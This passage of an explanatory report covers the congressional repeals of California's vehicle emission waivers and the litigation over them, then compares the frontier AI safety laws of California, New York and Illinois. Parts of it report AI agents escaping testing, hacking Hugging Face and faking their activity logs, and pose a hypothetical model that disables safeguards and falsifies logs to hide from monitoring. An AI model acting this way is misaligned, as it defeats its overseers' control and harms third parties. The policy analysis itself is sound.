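3. Congress generally has 60 days to act. If a Senate committee does nothing with a resolution of disapproval for 20 days, 30 senators can force it onto the calendar. The act limits debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. Most other bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.
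4. If the president signs the resolution, the rule loses its force. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing that.
5. Courts may not review any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the act.

The fourth step makes repeal last. A new administration cannot simply restore a waiver that Congress has cancelled, and it is unclear how different a new waiver would have to be. Howell expected that even California rules with "a passing resemblance" to the cancelled ones could spend years in litigation.

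The Congressional Review Act (CRA) applies only to rules, which was an obstacle because EPA had always treated waivers as orders. An agency issues an order when it applies existing law to one party's case. In 2009, EPA explained that it was applying the three tests in the Clean Air Act to one state's request, and that any effects on carmakers or other states came from other laws. Its waiver decisions stated that the CRA did not apply "because this action is not a rule".

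The oil refiners' trade association relied on that position in 2009. By 2021 it was arguing that a waiver was a "major rule", and it complained that classifying waivers as orders kept Congress from cancelling them quickly. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, its policy guide for the next Republican president. The guide recommended using the CRA against "quasi-regulatory actions".

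### The three repeals of 2025

On February 14, 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced in the Oval Office, alongside President Trump, that the agency would send Congress, as rules, three waivers the Biden administration had granted in its last two years. They covered the programs CARB was counting on to move California from gasoline and diesel to electric vehicles, and to clean up the diesel trucks sold in the meantime. The target for cars was 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

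| Program | What it required |
|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Cars II | Tighter limits on smog-forming pollution and greenhouse gases from 2026 models on, with all new passenger vehicles zero-emission by 2035 |
| Advanced Clean Trucks | Truck makers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks from 2024 models on, reaching 40 to 75 percent of sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck |
| Omnibus low-NOx rules | Lower exhaust limits for truck engines from 2024 models on, mainly to cut nitrogen oxides |

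GAO advised Congress in March that the waivers were orders. It had reached the same conclusion in 2023 about the waiver that EPA restored in 2022. In its view, a waiver decides one request on its particular facts and takes effect at once, while a rule applies general principles to the future. GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, it would be a rule of particular applicability because it concerns only California. GAO had also asked EPA why it was submitting the documents as rules after writing in them that they were not rules, but EPA did not explain.

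The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, heard arguments from both sides and agreed with GAO. The House still passed the three resolutions on April 30 and May 1.

Several senators did not want to override the parliamentarian, so on May 21 the majority leader, John Thune, proposed an interpretation that would let them avoid doing so. The Senate adopted it. Under this interpretation, a resolution qualifies for the fast track if it meets the CRA's own procedural requirements, or if GAO has found that the agency's action is a rule. The first condition allowed the resolutions to qualify despite GAO's advice. The Senate then passed all three by slim majorities, and Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

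Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. General Motors had dropped out of the lawsuit against California in 2020, so this was its second change of sides in five years.

Congress could use this shortcut only because California's vehicle standards need a federal waiver. State AI safety laws need no such permission, so an agency has nothing to submit to Congress for disapproval. To override such a law, Congress has to pass an ordinary bill, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. The 2025 votes did show that a Senate majority can reinterpret its procedures to get a result it badly wants, but applying the CRA to a state statute would stretch it much further than applying it to a waiver did.

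### *California v. United States*

California and ten other states sued in federal court in the Northern District of California on the day Trump signed the resolutions. Their main claim is that EPA had no authority to relabel finished orders as rules, and did so only as a pretext for a vote. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *California v. United States*, the states also argue that the repeals violated the CRA itself, the separation of powers and the Constitution's protections for states. They accuse Trump and EPA of failing in their duty to carry out the law faithfully. They ask the court to throw out the relabeling and find the resolutions unlawful.

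The states have a good argument that waivers are not rules, and GAO and the parliamentarian both agreed with them, but they may still lose. Congress could have cancelled the waivers with an ordinary law, and the filibuster is a Senate practice that the Constitution does not require. The CRA also reserves each house's right to change the act's procedures at any time. The states therefore need a judge to invalidate a measure that both houses passed and the president signed, because the Senate used the wrong procedure.

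Precedent is also against them. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court in northern California, held that passing a resolution of disapproval is an action under the CRA, so courts cannot hear claims that Congress violated the act in passing one. That bar may not apply to the constitutional claims or to the claim against EPA alone, but winning against EPA would not necessarily restore waivers that Congress has cancelled.

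In December 2025 the court refused to let Texas and several trade groups join the case as defendants because it found that the federal government would adequately represent their interests. It also refused to let an electric vehicle association join on the states' side. A trucking association and a construction industry group appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The main case was still pending before Judge Haywood Gilliam in early November 2026, nearly 17 months after the states filed it.

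### Howell's ruling on four older waivers

On June 12, 2026, a year to the day after Trump signed the repeals, EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more waivers:

- the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards;
- the 2013 waiver for the first Advanced Clean Cars program, which covered smog-forming pollution, greenhouse gases and zero-emission quotas;
- the 2022 decision that restored the part of that waiver EPA had withdrawn in 2019;
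- a waiver, published in January 2025, for small engines in equipment such as lawn mowers, leaf blowers and portable generators.

The CRA is written for rules that have not yet taken effect, and one of these waivers was almost 17 years old. EPA argued that earlier administrations had broken the law by never submitting the waivers to Congress, so Congress had not had its chance to review them. Under that theory, Congress could cancel almost any old agency decision by simple majority if the current administration was willing to call it a rule.

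California sued in Washington, D.C., ten days later. At a hearing in August, Judge Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide" what counts as a rule, but also questioned whether the court could hear the case at all (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). On September 2, Howell ruled for California and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a party that will probably win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm.

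#### Why the court could review the relabeling

EPA argued that it had only sent a report to Congress, an action the CRA bars courts from reviewing. Howell answered that EPA had taken two separate actions, first deciding that the waivers were rules and then reporting them.

The CRA shields the report from judicial review. But the act takes its definition of a rule from the APA, so anything that is a rule under the CRA must also be one under the APA. Courts regularly decide under the APA whether an agency has issued a rule or an order. If the bar on review also covered that question, Howell reasoned, an agency could call any action a rule, send it to Congress and avoid judicial review.

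EPA also denied that it had changed the waivers' status. Howell pointed out that, if that were true, the agency had told Congress something misleading. The judge chose to accept what EPA had told Congress, and accused it of inviting the court to engage in "Orwellian doublethink".

In *Ardelyx v. Kennedy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had said that judges must first check whether an agency's action is of the kind that a bar on review covers. That gave Howell a reason to ask what a rule is before applying the bar. EPA relied on *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a bar in immigration law broadly enough to cover the steps leading up to a decision. Howell thought that case was different because the immigration law covers any determination "with respect to" its subject, while the CRA covers only those "under this chapter".

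This part of the ruling is the most vulnerable on appeal. The CRA expressly bars courts from reviewing a "determination", and EPA had announced in June that it "has determined that each of these waivers is a rule under the CRA". That is hard to read as a determination under a different statute. Howell's stronger argument is that EPA's reading would let it send Congress a single factory's permit as a rule, and no court could review that decision.

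#### Where EPA was right

Howell wrote that EPA and the oil industry groups supporting it were "partially right", because Congress decides what to do with a report. The court could not order Congress to return the reports, ignore them or cancel a vote, and California did not ask it to.

This concession weakened California's claim to standing. The state most feared that Congress would repeal the waivers, but Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this harm could not give it standing to sue, because no court order could prevent a vote. Howell instead based California's standing on two lesser harms.

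One was the loss of a procedural right. Before an agency begins to withdraw a license, the APA normally requires it to tell the license holder what is wrong and allow time to fix it. That protection does not apply to rules. Howell acknowledged that California had somewhat overstated this loss, because an agency usually has to give notice and take comments before repealing a rule.

The other was the burden of preparing to do without the waivers. California relies on them in its plans for meeting federal air quality standards, and a state that fails to keep adequate plans can lose federal highway money. New measures take years to develop, so CARB had already begun diverting staff to look for replacements.

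#### The merits and the order

Howell had little argument to weigh on whether the waivers were rules, because EPA insisted that it had not relabeled them and so offered the court no reasons for doing so. Its press release did give one reason, that the waivers have "prospective, national effects" because other states adopt California's standards. Howell replied that a decision in one party's case can affect many others without becoming a rule, and that only a minority of states follow California. The first reply is stronger, because those states and California together account for about 40 percent of new car registrations, which is national influence by any ordinary measure.

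The injunction barred EPA from relabeling any more of California's waivers. It also required the agency to do everything within its control to restore the situation that existed before June 12, including withdrawing or correcting the press release.

### Congress votes anyway

In July, while that case was under way, EPA had sent Congress two more approvals, both for marine engines. The first, from 2023, let California extend its rule for ships in port to tankers and vehicle carriers. The rule requires certain ships to switch off their diesel engines at the dock and plug in to electric power, or else capture their exhaust. Container ships, cruise ships and refrigerated cargo ships have had to comply in stages since 2014, and CARB credits the rule with cutting their smog-forming emissions by 80 percent, according to *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (Stone,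 2026). The second approval covers harbor craft such as tugboats and ferries, which must have cleaner engines and soot filters. Tugboat operators say the filters are a fire risk.

On September 11, Howell ruled that EPA had acted improperly in sending these approvals to Congress too (Shepardson 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). The following week, the House voted to repeal both approvals (World Resources Institute 2026, *U.S. House Votes to Reverse California’s Clean Air Act Waivers*). The vote on the ship rule was 216 to 211.

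The administration appealed Howell's first ruling on September 15. In November, Thune and other senior Republican senators backed the appeal, arguing that Howell had "brazenly" taken over Congress's authority to run its own procedures despite an express ban on judicial review. The claim that Howell took over Congress's authority is hard to reconcile with events, since the ruling left Congress free to vote and the House promptly did. The serious question for the appeals court is whether the ban on review barred the ruling.

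Officials told Reuters that by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast track on the four waivers sent in June (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The Senate had been expected to vote on some of them in September but never did. Howell's ruling may have made senators hesitate, though it did not bar them from voting.

EPA had sent the marine approvals almost six weeks after the others, which is probably why the Senate could still act on them. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to repeal the ship approval and 50 to 39 to repeal the harbor craft approval, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). Four days later both resolutions were awaiting Trump's signature, according to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial Ship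 and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026). California is likely to sue.

The episode shows a limit of Howell's approach. A court can rule that EPA broke the law, but the ruling does not protect the waiver if a majority in Congress wants to act on the agency's report anyway.

Repeal may also change less at the docks than either side suggests. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have spent more than $400 million on electric connections for ships, and every container and cruise berth at the Port of Los Angeles already has one. That port's director expects ships to keep using them. Tankers and vehicle carriers, which came under the rule more recently, have had less time to adapt.

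### Two other lawsuits

The federal government has also challenged California's standards without going through Congress. In March 2026, the Justice Department sued CARB in the Eastern District of California, using an argument based on EPCA, the fuel economy law. Two trial courts rejected the same argument from carmakers in 2007. If the government wins, California would lose its greenhouse gas standards for cars even if every waiver survived, and a future EPA could not restore them by granting a new waiver.

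Four truck makers filed the other suit in August 2025 to get out of the Clean Truck Partnership, their agreement with California. It raises the question of whether a state can use a contract to enforce emissions rules that it can no longer impose as a regulator.

In 2000, the First Circuit ruled against Massachusetts, treating CARB's 1996 agreements with carmakers as contracts and not emission standards. The ruling helps California somewhat, because if the truck agreement is also a contract, the federal ban on state standards may not apply to it. But the 1996 agreements replaced a mandate that California had chosen to drop. In the truck case, CARB would be holding companies to standards that Congress has stopped it from enforcing, which looks much more like regulation.

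### What California can enforce now

California's position on December 7, 2026, was as follows.

| Standards | Status |
|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks and the Omnibus truck engine limits | Not enforceable since June 2025, unless the states win in northern California |
| 2009 greenhouse gas standards and the first Advanced Clean Cars program | Enforceable, but fuel producers are challenging the 2022 decision and the Justice Department is attacking limits on carbon dioxide |
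| Small engines | Enforceable, though industry groups have challenged the waiver in the Ninth Circuit |
| Tankers and vehicle carriers in port; newer harbor craft requirements | Enforceable until Trump signs the repeals |

Dozens of other waivers remain in force because EPA has never sent them to Congress. States that copied California's vehicle standards have kept or lost each one along with California.

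The surviving rules for cars include the first Advanced Clean Cars program, which tightened greenhouse gas limits only through the 2025 models. The repealed program was supposed to take over after that, so California has kept much of what it had already achieved but lost its schedule for going further. Reuters has reported that also repealing the four older waivers would bar the state "indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions". The CRA's restriction is narrower, forbidding only a new waiver that is substantially the same as a cancelled one. But if both the old and the new standards were cancelled, California would struggle to write a greenhouse gas rule that did not resemble one of them.

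Governor Gavin Newsom accused Republicans of using their "final days controlling Congress" to pass the marine repeals. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. A repeal needs a majority in each house, so Congress is very unlikely to pass more before 2029, even if the appeals court overturns Howell's injunction.

The new majority will find it much harder to reverse the repeals that have already happened, because that would take a new law, which Trump could veto. EPA can also still try to withdraw waivers without Congress, as it did in 2019. Relabeling waivers as rules could then eventually work against the people who devised it, because if granting a waiver counts as a rule, withdrawing one presumably does too. A later Congress could cancel the withdrawal by simple majority, with the president's signature, and bar EPA from repeating it.

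## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

By July 2026 three states had enacted safety laws for frontier models. None of these laws needs a federal waiver. California enacted the first, on its second attempt.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier AI companies to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted the bill's liability rules for developers among its most controversial provisions.

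Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders opposed it too. Newsom vetoed it that September because he thought it was too stringent and too uniform, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. He then asked a group of AI researchers for an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers and more independent scrutiny of their models.

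The congressional letter has looked less convincing since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the members who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks the federal government is the better regulator.

### What SB 53 requires

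Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability rules. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

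The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
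- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable and what it does if one is. It must also describe how the company protects model weights (a model's learned numbers) from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the law sets no minimum for any of this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could publish a weak framework and comply with it fully. It could also weaken a strong one, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

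CARB sets numerical emissions limits for cars, whereas SB 53 lets AI companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rules yet. It is a reasonable way to begin, but it depends on the state being able to check what companies disclose.

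When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

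#### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
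3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain incident reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

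SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

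Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no fine under it for ignoring them.

#### Accepting a federal standard

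In the 2009 agreement on greenhouse gases, California treated cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own. SB 53 allows something similar for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules. A developer can then comply with California's rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and meeting it, even if that standard doesn't require any report to California.

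If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, much as CARB promised to accept the later federal car standards only if they stayed strict enough. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that follows a federal standard must still produce the framework and transparency reports that California requires.

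### How New York and Illinois compare

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing some risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to SB 53.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

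| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
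| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |

When Governor Hochul signed New York's bill, her office announced the deadline, the penalties and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Illinois starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which also says that Illinois has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower channels. Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart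 from the audits.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required large developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final bill requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois adopted an audit requirement with an earlier start date.

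Under the Illinois law, an auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini notes that the company must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published and anything else reasonably necessary. The company must then post a summary of the findings and a redacted report. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

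### One incident, reported to three states

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses a frontier model for its own research. On March 1, 2028, the developer discovers that the model switched off some safeguards and has been falsifying its activity logs to hide this from the company's monitoring software. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and no one is hurt. The company concludes the same day that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the fourth kind of incident in California's law, and it would probably count in New York and Illinois as well, because their laws are so similar.

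The company would have 72 hours, until March 4, to tell New York and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It would have until March 16 to tell California. The report to California must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

If the company also saw an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert the police or another suitable authority in California within 24 hours. Illinois would also require it to notify law enforcement.

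California's longer deadline would make little practical difference here. A company that has already informed New York and Illinois under their shorter deadlines has little reason to delay telling California, especially since California lets it amend the report later.

### Why the Hugging Face attack went unreported

The July 2026 attack was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules. California received no report, although OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

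According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a hidden message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident.

The fourth kind of incident is harder to judge, because the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Mission Local describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation. The text therefore gives the state more grounds to demand a report than Snow's answer suggests. Snow may still have been right, because the deception must also show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define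 how large an increase is material.

Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, believes it would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders a right to inspect. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate the attack only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to examine just 18 days of activity and not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI, which once fought SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

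### Are the laws converging?

A state that adopts California's car standards must copy them exactly. No federal law requires state AI laws to match, but legislators have chosen to copy much from one another. New York started with a stricter bill and amended it to bring it closer to California's. Illinois modeled its law largely on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and added audits.

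The three states have converged mainly on rules the companies could accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest proposals mirroring industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Illinois's audit requirement, signed into law a few days after that period ended, is a partial exception.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as "a de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" to which Illinois has added. For now, the first description is more accurate on the points where the laws differ. A developer can satisfy all three states on those points by reporting within 72 hours and paying for one audit, because each law adds duties without forbidding what another requires. Carmakers did not always have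 that option. In 1979, Ford lost its case for selling its California cars nationwide.

The laws could still become less alike. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If California changes them, the definitions in New York and Illinois will not change unless those states' legislatures act. No equivalent of the third-vehicle rule stops another state from adding requirements.

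The same independence makes each AI law harder to get rid of. New York lost its electric car quota in the 1990s because California had dropped the quota it was copied from, but Illinois would keep its audits if California repealed SB 53.

California and Illinois both limit their cities' freedom to regulate AI. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois went further and reserved AI regulation to the state. Both legislatures evidently see some merit in the argument against a patchwork of rules, at least within their own borders.

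### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has led to accusations but no known penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

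The largest state case against a frontier developer relies on older law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute in its heading, but not SB 53. The penalties sought also differ from those in SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

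Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits both when they involve catastrophic risk or a company's published framework, but the general laws have two advantages for the state. They do not require a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to prove for an attack that exposed five customer datasets. They also let Bonta ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law covers many kinds of unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

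OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

The state's investigation has already produced information that the reporting rules did not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling, alleging that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun. But if the figure of 80 is right,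 SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most of what a regulator would want to know about.

Other companies may be next. In September, Bonta said the attorney general's office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### Have companies changed what they do elsewhere?

In one sense SB 53 already applies nationwide, because anyone in the country can read a safety framework on a company's website, and the company normally offers the same model in every state. That is why Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) credits the three states with creating "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, which matches the share of new cars registered in California and the states that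 follow its emissions standards. Market share probably matters less for AI than for cars, though, since one model usually serves every state.

There is little evidence on whether companies have become more careful. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, so for those companies the law made an existing practice compulsory. It may have had more effect on companies that published little, but nobody seems to have compared what developers did before and after January 2026. New York's and Illinois' laws have not taken effect, so they provide little evidence yet.

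*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. SB 53 only partly supports the second claim. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, which was not true of a voluntary promise, but it can still promise less. This gap matters because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly retreating from earlier commitments, according to KQED.

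The attack itself led to the clearest change in testing practice in 2026. In its August account of the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. By then, California's emergency office had said that SB 53 did not require a report, and Bonta had not yet announced an investigation.

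## Court challenges to state AI laws

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so anyone who wants to have one struck down has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to start bringing such cases.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump set out the plan in an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It complains that companies face "50 discordant" state standards, and it gives several agencies work to do:

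- The Justice Department must create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.
- Commerce must also deny states on the list some of the money left in a federal program for extending high-speed internet. Other agencies must consider giving grants only to states that have no such laws or that promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts.
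- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo to Department of Justice staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The other agencies missed their deadlines. By June 22, Commerce had not published its list or the funding conditions, and the FTC had not issued its statement, according to a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The FCC could not start until Commerce finished.

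The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) points out that an executive order cannot invalidate a state statute. This order instructs federal agencies and doesn't bind the states. An FCC rule could preempt state law, but only if Congress had given the commission power over AI models, which is doubtful because the commission's governing statute is about communications. The funding conditions also depend on authority from Congress, which controls federal spending, and the order directs Commerce to withhold money only as far as federal law allows.

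The order could still discourage legislators from passing laws that might lose their state a grant or provoke a lawsuit. There was little sign of that by mid-June, when ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law three weeks later.

### The argument from interstate commerce

The order lists interstate commerce first among the grounds for lawsuits. Three months earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, had published a detailed version of that argument, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy accept that states may punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI within their borders. They object to state laws on how companies develop models, for three main reasons.

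1. Companies all over the country pay the costs, while the benefit to the state's own residents is uncertain. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.
2. Such laws control what companies do in other states. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any model deployed in the state. A developer in Texas could be liable because another company had used its model in a New York service.
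3. Small developers cannot avoid the costs. A startup can't easily keep its product out of one state, and if it publishes its model for anyone to download, it can't control where people use it.

The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped enclosures, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and the producers put the industry's costs at $290 million to $348 million. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5 to 4.

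All nine justices refused to treat a state law as presumptively invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. That greatly weakens the second reason. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 Eighth Circuit ruling that struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices, but that law set prices for sales between companies outside Minnesota. The frontier safety laws don't control the terms of sales in other states.

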